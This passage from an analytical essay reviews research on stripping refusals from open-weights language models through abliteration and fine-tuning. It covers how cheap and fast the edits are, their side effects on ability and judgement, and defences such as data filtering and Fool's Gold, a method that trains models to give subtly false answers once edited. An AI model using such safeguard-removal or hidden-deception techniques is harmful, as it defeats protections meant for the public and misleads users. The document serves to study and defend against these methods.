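The same edited model still refused 51% of cybercrime requests from public test sets, down from 88%. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that an edited model mostly complied with requests that resembled the ones they had used to make the edit, and complied less as requests became less similar. This could explain some of the contradictory reports from people who use edited models. The person who makes an edit may see almost no refusals because they test it on similar requests, while someone who downloads the model and asks about other topics sees many.

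Young's results show a similar dependence on subject matter. Many of his edited models refused none of the 200 requests for malicious code but still refused some of the others. Gemma was an exception. After one class of edit, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points lower on requests from the public test sets. A researcher could therefore have concluded that removal had become much harder or slightly easier, depending on which requests they used.

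Editors may still be able to remove refusals on particular subjects. Hadetskyi and colleagues were trying to preserve most refusals, so the ones that remained in their edited version of Kimi K2 are partly a sign of success. They report that public edited copies of the same model refuse between 0 and 20% of requests across all the subjects they tested. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which is an imperfect method, but their own selective version refused far more often than the public copies. At least for Kimi K2, people could get a copy that had lost most of its refusals in every category.

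### Time, money and skill

Removal takes little time on a mid-sized model. Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes for one class of edit and 81 minutes for the other, on a single data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. Those times don't include testing the result properly.

In May 2026, the Financial Times used a freely available tool to edit Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the story. The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a poison. This is good evidence that people outside the field can carry out an edit, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the edit removed refusals, because the newspaper describes answers to particular prompts and gives no refusal rate over a larger set.

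The tool's developer told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The search times that Young recorded make the claim plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the copy the developer made that day. The edit may not have worked, since Young's results for Gemma-4-31B show that an afternoon's editing could produce either a copy that refuses almost nothing or one that refuses as much as the original. Google did not dispute the general point and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

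Money is not much of a barrier either. The estimates given earlier for models with 70 billion weights were under $5 for abliteration and under $200 for fine-tuning, which Hadley says reduced refusals to roughly 1%. Both estimates come from experiments on models that are now at least two years old, and they exclude the cost of failed attempts, which may be higher for newer models if Young's experience is typical.

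Removal also takes less skill than it used to. The computer scientist Kawin Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that it might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but is now much easier for the average person. An automated tool does most of what a researcher had to do by hand in 2024. Some skill still helps in judging whether an edit has worked, because the tool's count of refusals can be off by several points in either direction.

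### The largest models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of 2026. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), an earlier study by Young, compared four tools on sixteen models with no more than 14 billion weights each. His later study included models with up to 32 billion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights are scheduled for release in late July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

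The best evidence on whether size matters comes from Hadetskyi and colleagues, who tested 24 models ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights. Size did not predict how well the edit worked. Kimi K2 lost 22.8 points of refusal, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, lost none. Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 points, and the slightly larger Qwen3-14B lost only 1.4. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can still remove Mistral Large's refusals, although they do so for all subjects at once.

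The researchers concluded that a model's safety training and architecture were better predictors than its size. I would be cautious about the conclusion on safety training.

All the models trained with the apparently resistant methods belong to the Qwen3 family, so something else about that family could explain the result. The paper also describes GLM-4.7 as fully resistant in its text but lists it as partly susceptible in its table.

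There is also no clear evidence that size protects a model against fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger and more capable models, both open and closed, can be more vulnerable to some harmful fine-tuning than smaller, less capable ones.

Larger models do need more expensive hardware. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, and Hadetskyi and colleagues used a server with eight data-centre processors. Their whole experiment, covering 24 models and six edit strengths, took about 600 processor-hours, which is well within a small company's budget but not most individuals'.

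There seem to be no independent measurements of the largest models of 2026 after editing. Hadley wrote in July that it was not publicly known whether the newest releases at this scale resist removal, and that he knew of no major developer that had published its own test. The closest thing to an official evaluation is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested the unedited model before the planned release of its weights.

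They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. For offensive cyber requests, there may be little refusal to remove. These findings don't cover other subjects. An earlier model from the same developer, Kimi K2.6, refused 94.9% of the biology requests in *RefusalBench*, the highest rate of any model tested.

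Hadley argues that size is a logistical obstacle, which disappears once someone with enough hardware edits a large model and lets other people use it over the internet. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a company was already selling access to an edited version of GLM-5.3 through a web browser. GLM-5.3 is a later version of GLM-5.2, which the British and American institutes had rated the most cyber-capable open-weights model as of June. The company presents the service as a tool for security testing. Customers don't need the hardware to run the model or the skill to edit it, and at the time of the report the company had not introduced robust identity checks.

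## Willingness, ability and changed judgement after removal

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but not whether its answers are good or whether it still behaves as it used to on subjects it never refused. An edited model could answer everything and get most of it wrong. It could also keep its skills but make different judgements from the original when a question has no clear answer. The claim that editing removes refusals "without loss" therefore needs evidence about ability and other behaviour as well as willingness.

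Young cites three results that seem to count against the claim, but only the first comes from edited weights. Coding models with edited weights complied but succeeded only as far as their size allowed. A temporary change to models' internal activity more than quadrupled unsafe compliance but barely raised their score on security tasks. When a jailbreak got past a model's refusals, accuracy fell by up to 92%.

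### Coding models that complied and still failed

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (*Willing but Unable*, 2026) wanted insecure code to train programs that detect security flaws. They gave models 70 pieces of safe Python code and asked them to introduce SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The models came from one family and had 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Each model received every request three times before abliteration and three times after. An answer counted as a success if at least one of three automatic checkers flagged it and two of the researchers then confirmed the flaw.

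In each cell of the table, the first figure is for longer web programs and the second for short snippets.

| Model size | Refused before editing | Succeeded before editing | Succeeded after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After editing, no model refused more than 2% of either kind of request. The effect of the edit is clearest in the middle model, which had refused 44 of 60 requests for the longer programs and succeeded in 13 of the 16 it attempted, or 81%. The edited copy attempted all 60 and succeeded in 90%. The edit mostly turned refusals into attempts, and these succeeded about as often as the original model's attempts. The largest model had refused everything before editing, so its original answers did not show whether it could do the task.

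Editing did not help the smallest model, which had rarely refused before. When the model failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed an unrelated part of the program. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals "does not create capability that is missing".

Scores did not rise steadily with model size. The 14-billion-weight model was no better than the 7-billion one on longer programs and only about 7 points better on short ones, so the main gap is between the smallest model and the other two. The experiment covered only one flaw, one programming language and one model family. It is weaker evidence that editing leaves ability intact, because the researchers rejected any edited copy whose ordinary output had deteriorated too far, and they had no tests to check whether the altered programs still ran properly.

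### A small gain on security tasks

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, suppressed the refusal direction while the models were running, without changing the weights. This is closer to abliteration than to jailbreaking because it acts on the same internal signal, but it doesn't produce an edited model that others could download. They tested three small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, on 30 defensive tasks such as repairing vulnerable code and analysing software patches. With refusal suppressed, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.50. They also tested ten misuse requests unrelated to the defensive tasks, and the share answered with procedural language rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

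The small gain is not very surprising, because the original models had refused only 17% of the security tasks. Refusals could explain at most 0.17 of the 0.54 that the models lost. The rest came from tasks they attempted and got wrong, and making a model more willing doesn't help with those. Suppressing a random direction reduced refusals just as much and brought the score to 0.47, so some of the gain may have come from disturbing the models in any way.

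Unsafe compliance rose from 3 to 14 of 30 answers after the refusal direction was removed, based on ten requests to each of three models. The random direction did not raise it, which suggests that the refusal direction was responsible for the increase, though the sample is small. The test did not check whether the procedures in those answers would have worked, so it measured willingness rather than ability.

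The effect on ability was also unstable. In a pilot with fewer tasks, the same kind of suppression lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. In the main experiment, suppressing four directions together gave a score of 0.51 with no increase in unsafe compliance. I would not use the headline figures to conclude much about edited models in general, let alone models ten or a hundred times larger.

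### Where the 92% loss comes from

Answers to dangerous requests are hard to evaluate because the evaluator needs expertise and usually has no version of the same model without refusals for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by teaching models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, including school mathematics. They then used eight methods to get past these artificial refusals, seven that work through the prompt and one that uses fine-tuning.

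They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so remaining refusals do not count as errors. If a model originally got 90% of questions right and gets 45% of its answers right after the jailbreak, the tax is 50%. A 92% tax would lower the same model's accuracy from 90% to about 7%.

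The largest losses in accuracy came from methods in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target model complies. Other jailbreaks got past refusals about as well and barely reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues associate the large losses with methods that substantially change the instructions, plausibly because a heavily rewritten question may be harder to answer correctly. Someone using an edited model can ask the question plainly and avoid this loss.

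A model taught to refuse arithmetic may not be much like one with ordinary safety training, so the researchers also reworded mathematics problems to trigger a model's existing refusals, for example by making them about bombs. Because rewording could itself cause mistakes, they wrote other versions about things like unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve in that form.

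If some jailbreaks recover nearly all of a model's original accuracy, then teaching the model to refuse cannot have destroyed much of its ability, which supports the sceptic.

### Test scores after editing

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that editing models to remove refusal caused almost no change in general exam scores. Young later compared 42 edited versions of newer models with their originals on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points on a single test could be due to chance.

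Most people would use public copies, so the results for those matter more to the dispute. The four public copies that had refused less than Young's best edits kept average scores within one point of the originals'. This counts against the complaint in the Hacker News thread that edited models are always noticeably less capable, although many of the copies people complain about may be worse than these four.

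Editing can seriously reduce a model's abilities. An older OLMo model scored 13.2 points lower on a programming test after one of Young's edits. He also tried a modified edit on Gemma-4-31B, meant to correct for how that model rescales its layers' output. It removed 19.9 points more refusal than the uncorrected version, but the model lost an average of 21.4 points across the five tests and 53 points on one of the programming tests. The OLMo edit and the corrected Gemma edit both stayed within his limit on how much the model's predictions for the first token of harmless answers could change. Across all the models he checked, that measure did not correlate with loss of ability.

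A measure based on whole answers did better. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probability the edited models gave them. A score of 0.1 means an edited model gives each token of the original answer about 10% less probability on average. The four public copies scored between 0.085 and 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for his best edits. The public copies had kept their test scores, but their ordinary answers had moved further from the originals'.

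All but one of the 42 edits significantly reduced refusals of the harmless prompts, and the exception had failed to remove refusals at all. A user who mainly wanted to get rid of over-refusal would probably consider the reduction an improvement.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* describes a legitimate use of refusal removal. After the researchers edited Llama 3.3 70B, refusals to translate or summarise court documents fell from 6.8% to zero, but unwanted disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. The edited model kept most of its general ability, but it did worse on truthfulness and complied far more with harmful requests. The researchers call the effect on translation and summary quality nearly neutral, though their automatic judges agreed only roughly about quality. The truthfulness result is consistent with the small drop Arditi and colleagues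 measured earlier.

### Decisions about shares

Most of these tests have right answers, so they would miss a change in how a model decides when the evidence is unclear. Fafuła (2026) tried to measure such a change in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that no model refused. Fafuła is an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund, and the study is a preprint that appeared without peer review.

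Each model played a research director who had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks, using reports from simulated analysts and the transcript of a debate between them. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, with 18 weekly decisions about each. Fafuła tested the original and an edited version of one Gemma model and one Qwen model, and collected five answers per decision from each version, for a total of 21,600. Both versions of a model always received the same evidence.

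He chose the task because short-term share price movements are close to random. If no model can predict them, a consistent difference between two versions must come from something like temperament rather than skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove and any change would be a side effect.

The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen the difference was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered a prediction of this effect before collecting the data. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both versions were given the same reports and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

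Neither edited model predicted prices better than its original. Gemma's edited version did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as one would expect from a model that simply predicts rises more often.

The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma. Fafuła argues that this rules out the explanation that edited models just speak more freely, because both should then have become more confident. His argument seems weaker than he suggests, because Gemma's average changed so little. The share of Gemma's answers with a confidence of 0.6 or less changed more clearly, rising from 16% to 30%, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data. The threshold he had registered in advance captured almost no answers from any model.

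Both versions of Gemma nearly always repeated their prediction when asked the same question again, so Gemma's lower confidence did not make its decisions less consistent. When the task required them to criticise their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" and more words such as "although". This finding is exploratory too, because Fafuła finalised the list of words only after the run.

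General damage does not seem to explain the optimism well. Every model gave all its answers in the required format, and the two Qwen versions followed the detailed instructions equally well. The edited Gemma did worse in one respect, since 85% of its answers named a concrete price or level that would change its answer, compared with 95% for the unedited version.

#### How far the result extends

The study covers two model families, one task, one language (Polish) and edited copies from a single maker, whose procedure is not fully public. Another maker's copies might behave differently. The models played only one professional role, and Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism could be part of a more general positivity.

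The study also lacked a control edit like the one David and Gervais used, which disturbs a model by a similar amount without targeting refusal. Without one, it's hard to say whether the optimism came from removing refusal in particular or from changing the weights at all. Removing refusal could plausibly be the cause, since Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represents refusal or something closer to danger, and a model that represents danger less strongly might well be more optimistic about a share. But nobody has tested this for the two models in the study, and Fafuła leaves the mechanism to future work.

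Problems in his own experiments are a reason for caution about other studies of downloaded copies. In a pilot, the original and edited models had been compressed in different ways, and the main finding changed when he used uncompressed versions. He later found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. A user who downloads such a copy may get both the edit and the garbled instructions, and would have trouble telling which had changed the model's behaviour.

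### What "without loss" can mean

Whether an edit counts as lossless depends on what someone wants the model for. A person who wants help with a harmful task needs only the abilities that task requires, and would hardly care if the edit also changed unrelated judgements, such as making the model more optimistic about Polish shares. The best public edited copies appear to lose very little of the ability such a person needs, but the evidence is indirect because it comes mainly from ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

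A business that uses an edited model to make or support decisions may want the original model's judgement with fewer refusals, but Fafuła's results suggest that the judgement could change somewhat too. His study is too narrow to show how common or how large such changes are, but a good score on a mathematics test would not rule them out.

The sceptical argument requires only that a copy remain capable enough to be useful for harm, which is the weaker sense of "without loss". The evidence so far supports that version of premise 2 fairly well for mid-sized models.

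Even a lossless edit gives access only to what the original model could already do. If the model never learned the relevant chemistry or programming, the edited copy will produce a poor attempt or a confident mistake. This is why some developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of their models.

A model that refuses a task may or may not be able to do it. Carleo's largest model refused every request and turned out to be very good at the task. Another model might have the same refusal rate but almost no relevant knowledge.

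Adding ability takes further training. When David and Gervais fine-tuned their small models on 240 security examples, the average score rose to 0.87, compared with 0.50 from suppressing refusal. Some of that increase may come from practice with the kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. On four repair tasks where a program tested the code, the pass rate rose only from 25% to 50%. Still, fine-tuning gave the models new material to learn from, which removing refusals alone does not. Someone who wants to increase a model's dangerous abilities has to find such material and train on it.

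## Safeguards built to survive editing

Developers who expect people to edit their models can try to make the models keep refusing harmful requests after an edit, or they can withhold hazardous knowledge during training so that a model without refusals can provide less of it. Young found no general trend towards resistance to editing among newer releases, but some researchers have tried to create it.

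### Tamper resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

Researchers usually measure the training needed to remove a safeguard in steps or tokens. A step is one update to the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples. The token count is the total amount of text processed. Neither is a good measure of difficulty, because someone with the hardware, code and expertise for 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

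Abliteration needs no examples of harmful answers, so a lack of such data does not protect refusals. But teaching a model facts it never learned requires text that contains those facts, which can be harder to get than computing time.

Even if a defence makes refusal harder to remove, only one person may need to do the work, since they can share the edited copy with everyone else. A defence therefore weakens the sceptic's argument only if it is hard enough to undo that good edited copies do not appear, or appear much later.

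### Protecting the refusal

#### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a signal that people editing the model can easily find. They had a language model write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, then explains why the request is unethical. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful. They then applied the same kind of abliteration to the original and retrained models.

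| Model | Original: refusal before and after editing | Retrained: refusal before and after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The edit reduced refusal by less than 10 percentage points in the retrained models, compared with about 80 in the originals. It also did more damage to general ability in two of the retrained models. Scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by 4.6 points in Llama 2 and 5.2 in the smallest Qwen model, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 in the originals. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other functions, which would make it harder to remove without damaging them. But the third retrained model lost only half a point, so entanglement can't fully explain the protection.

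These results are promising, but the largest model tested had 7 billion weights, and the researchers tried only one kind of edit. They also counted refusals by asking a language model whether each answer was safe, so they might have counted an edited model as refusing when it wrote only the harmless overview.

#### Rebuilding and disguising the refusal

Another approach suppresses the refusal signal during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Fool's Gold* describes DeepRefusal, which works this way. If the method succeeds, the model can still refuse after an editor has removed the usual signal. A related method simulates a particularly damaging edit during training and teaches the model to withstand it. In that method's own evaluation, between 49% and 68% of attempts still got past the defence, depending on the edit.

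A developer can also leave the model's refusal behavior unchanged and make its signal harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a way to do this by changing the weights directly. Some layers normally write the refusal signal into the model's internal activity. Truong changes them to write random values instead, then adjusts later layers to respond to those values as they would have to the original signal. The released model should behave much as before, but someone who compares its activity on harmful and harmless requests should see a smaller difference.

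Truong measured the effect with a refusal score, where higher numbers mean more refusal. Editing lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7 without protection and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without protection and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The score is not a percentage, so it does not show how many harmful requests each edited model would answer.

The improvement in Gemma was larger, but the protection lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34% even before anyone edited the model. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they wanted people to use. Llama lost only 1.4 points on the same test.

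The disguise is also useless if the undisguised weights are public, because an editor can start from those. A developer would have to apply it before the first release, so it can't protect the many models people have already downloaded.

#### Training against harmful fine-tuning

Other defences try to make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. Some simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that later attempts make less progress. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous material while keeping that activity much the same on ordinary text.

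Researchers who propose these defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Later tests found some defences far weaker than claimed, and according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

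### Giving false answers once refusals are gone

*Fool's Gold*, a study from Microsoft, assumes that an editor will succeed. It trains a model to behave normally when released, but to give subtly wrong answers to hazardous chemistry and biology requests once someone has removed its refusals. The answers are fluent and confident, and each is meant to contain an error in a critical detail. The safeguard can work even if some answers are correct, as long as a large share are wrong and the user can't tell which. Acting on any answer then risks a failed attempt, which in these subjects wastes time and money.

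A model can learn a behavior that appears only after an edit it has never undergone, as the study showed with a harmless marker phrase. When the model learned the phrase while the software simulated the edit, it used the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. When it learned the phrase in the ordinary way, it used it in 78% of its answers before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

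The study then trained eight models to give false answers, and seven met criteria set in advance. After editing, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to an automatic judge. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited copies without the defence. A human expert's checks suggest that the real increase is about half as large. Even without this training, the smaller gpt-oss model gave fatally flawed answers 45% of the time after editing.

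#### Whether this is acceptable

Computer security has long used decoys, such as fake documents that waste an intruder's time. The model's false answers can seem just as defensible, because a person trying to make a chemical weapon has a weak claim to accurate instructions, and the false answers are meant to appear only after someone has deliberately removed the refusals.

Even if a false chemical procedure fails, it could injure the person who follows it or someone nearby. In an audit of 448 answers, the study found that 6.9% of those from protected models might be more hazardous than the correct version, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models.

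People also use edited models for legitimate work, such as the translation of criminal court documents described earlier, and they may not know that the original developer trained the model to mislead them. In one model, the false answers spread to kinds of harmful task that the training had not covered. After editing, 41% of the protected model's answers on those tasks had fatal flaws, compared with 8% without protection. People who make innocent requests that sound harmful would also get false answers.

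The defence can also affect people who use the protected model without editing it. The protected version of the smaller gpt-oss model gave specific wrong values in ordinary laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often than the unprotected version. These users have not tried to bypass a safeguard, so the argument about intruders does not apply to them.

Telling users about the defence would help with some of this without ruining it, because people who know that some answers are false would still not know which ones. *Fool's Gold* holds that any release would need a notice disclosing the defence and a way to trace where an edited copy came from. But anyone who shares an edited copy can leave out the notice, so the people most likely to need it may never see it. A developer could also use the same training method to hide misleading behaviour for less defensible reasons than safety,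 which would give users grounds to distrust any developer who adopted it.

The method seems easiest to defend for a narrow set of dangerous procedures, and only if the developer could show that the false versions were safer than the true ones. *Fool's Gold* acknowledges that this problem is unsolved, and none of its protected models has been released.

### Withholding the knowledge

All of these defences leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Data filtering instead keeps hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ignorance survives further training.

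The researchers chose facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons, so they could study the problem without spreading dangerous information. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions to measure how many of these facts a model had learned.

The filter had one or two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. When the second stage was used, a small classifier determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including examples that experts had sorted into hazardous and ordinary biology.

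The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Both versions removed a lot of harmless material because the researchers preferred that to missing something hazardous.

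Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, or about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors. A bad filter could waste more computation than that because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again.

#### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

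The public test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

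#### Retraining the filtered models

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences that developers add after pretraining.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopaedia articles also did not increase their knowledge of the targeted subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same treatment. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents will therefore probably not undo the filtering by accident.

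Filtering probably lasts longer because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject, which takes more text and more training.

Whether 10,000 steps is enough depends on which resource an attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much computation in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text was already available.

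O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to retraining to be getting the text. The datasets and tests used in this field cost more than $200,000 to create, and they cover only fairly harmless facts. Assembling dangerous material could take much scarcer expertise, but nobody yet knows how good such a collection would have to be for the retraining to work. The researchers already had a large collection, so their experiment did not measure how hard it would be for someone else to make one.

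### Limits of filtering

#### Facts in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the targeted subject and gave the models scientific abstracts that contained the answers. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search tool could therefore look up some of what the filter had removed.

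O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added risk is limited, because a person with the same search tool could find the information directly. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering may also make a model worse at searching for information about a subject it knows nothing about, just as human novices search for technical information less well than experts do. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

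Adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data made it much worse at using facts supplied in its prompt. The two defences worked better together than separately on several tests, but no combination withstood every attempt to undo it.

Besides filtering the training data, the researchers tried teaching the models false information about the subject. They had a language model rewrite documents to include errors, then mixed these into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. It often raised the models' scores on the targeted subject, perhaps because the false documents still taught them enough biology to guess well. *Fool's Gold* had more success because it trained models to give false answers under certain conditions, without trying to replace what they knew.

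#### Knowledge with legitimate uses

Some hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on closely related skills. A model that never learned how attackers break into systems might be little help to people defending those systems. Filtering training data may therefore be less useful against computer attacks than against biological ones.

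Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. Some professionals would keep access to the knowledge, but others who rely on open weights for the same work would still lose it.

#### The filter in gpt-oss

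Casper and colleagues cite a study that found data filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They suggest that a filter's success may depend on details of its implementation. They could not identify which details mattered, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

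#### Tendencies such as toxicity

Filtering also seems much better at removing facts than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. In the earlier research, filtering had sometimes made models easier to manipulate with certain prompts.

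O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. They suggest that a model can develop toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because neither requires such precise knowledge. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

If they are right, filtering cannot replace refusals for every kind of misuse. A model needs no rare scientific facts to write abuse or harassment, so filtering out those facts does not prevent such output once someone has removed the model's refusals.

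### Evidence from protein models

Developers of biological models trained on genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text have relied on filtering the training data more than on other safeguards. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the first test of how well such filtering lasts in protein models of different sizes. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all available proteins and some on all but the viral ones. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely unchanged.

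The effect was stronger in larger models. In one test, models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins. This suggests that filtering might remain useful as developers build larger models.

But fine-tuning on the filtered-out proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and it took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

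The computing required is similar to the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, but most of the missing protein data is public, while the text needed to retrain a language model on a hazardous subject may not be. Filtering may therefore protect a model mainly while the withheld material is hard to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

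They found some support for the second option. When they removed only some viral families, the models mostly did worse on those families and did not infer the missing information from the others. If that holds more widely, restricting access to a limited set of data could make filtering last longer. However, the study measured how well models handle viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm. They also trained only one model per combination of size and filter, all with the same basic design.

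### What developers report

Developers of popular open-weights models say more about which safeguards they use than about how well those safeguards survive editing. OpenAI describes refusal training for gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues say data filtering is widely used, and cite Meta's technical report for Llama 3 and Google's for Gemma 3 as examples.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result. The claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether a model lacks a particular kind of knowledge.

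Tests of edited versions are rarer. Casper and colleagues found no such tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weights models. The only exception they knew of for harmful fine-tuning was gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had reported such tests before release. For most other models, developers have not published the information needed to compare tamper resistance.

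## Whether refusals still hold back ordinary users

A competent person can still remove the refusals from most open-weights models, despite the defences that researchers have tried. One reply is that, even so, refusals prevent some misuse if some ordinary users give up when a model refuses. How much they prevent depends on how many people give up, how easily the others can find a model with its refusals removed, and how much harm the people who give up would have done.

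Suppose we sort would-be misusers into groups. If *n* is the number of people in a group, *s* the share of them who stop when a model refuses, and *h* the harm each would have done, then, adding up over all the groups:

share of people stopped = Σ(*n* × *s*) / Σ*n*

share of harm prevented = Σ(*n* × *s* × *h*) / Σ(*n* × *h*)

Ease of access affects both results through *s*, because someone who can find an edited model in a minute is less likely to give up. Strictly, *h* should include only marginal risk, the harm the model adds beyond what the person could have done without it.

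### An example with invented numbers

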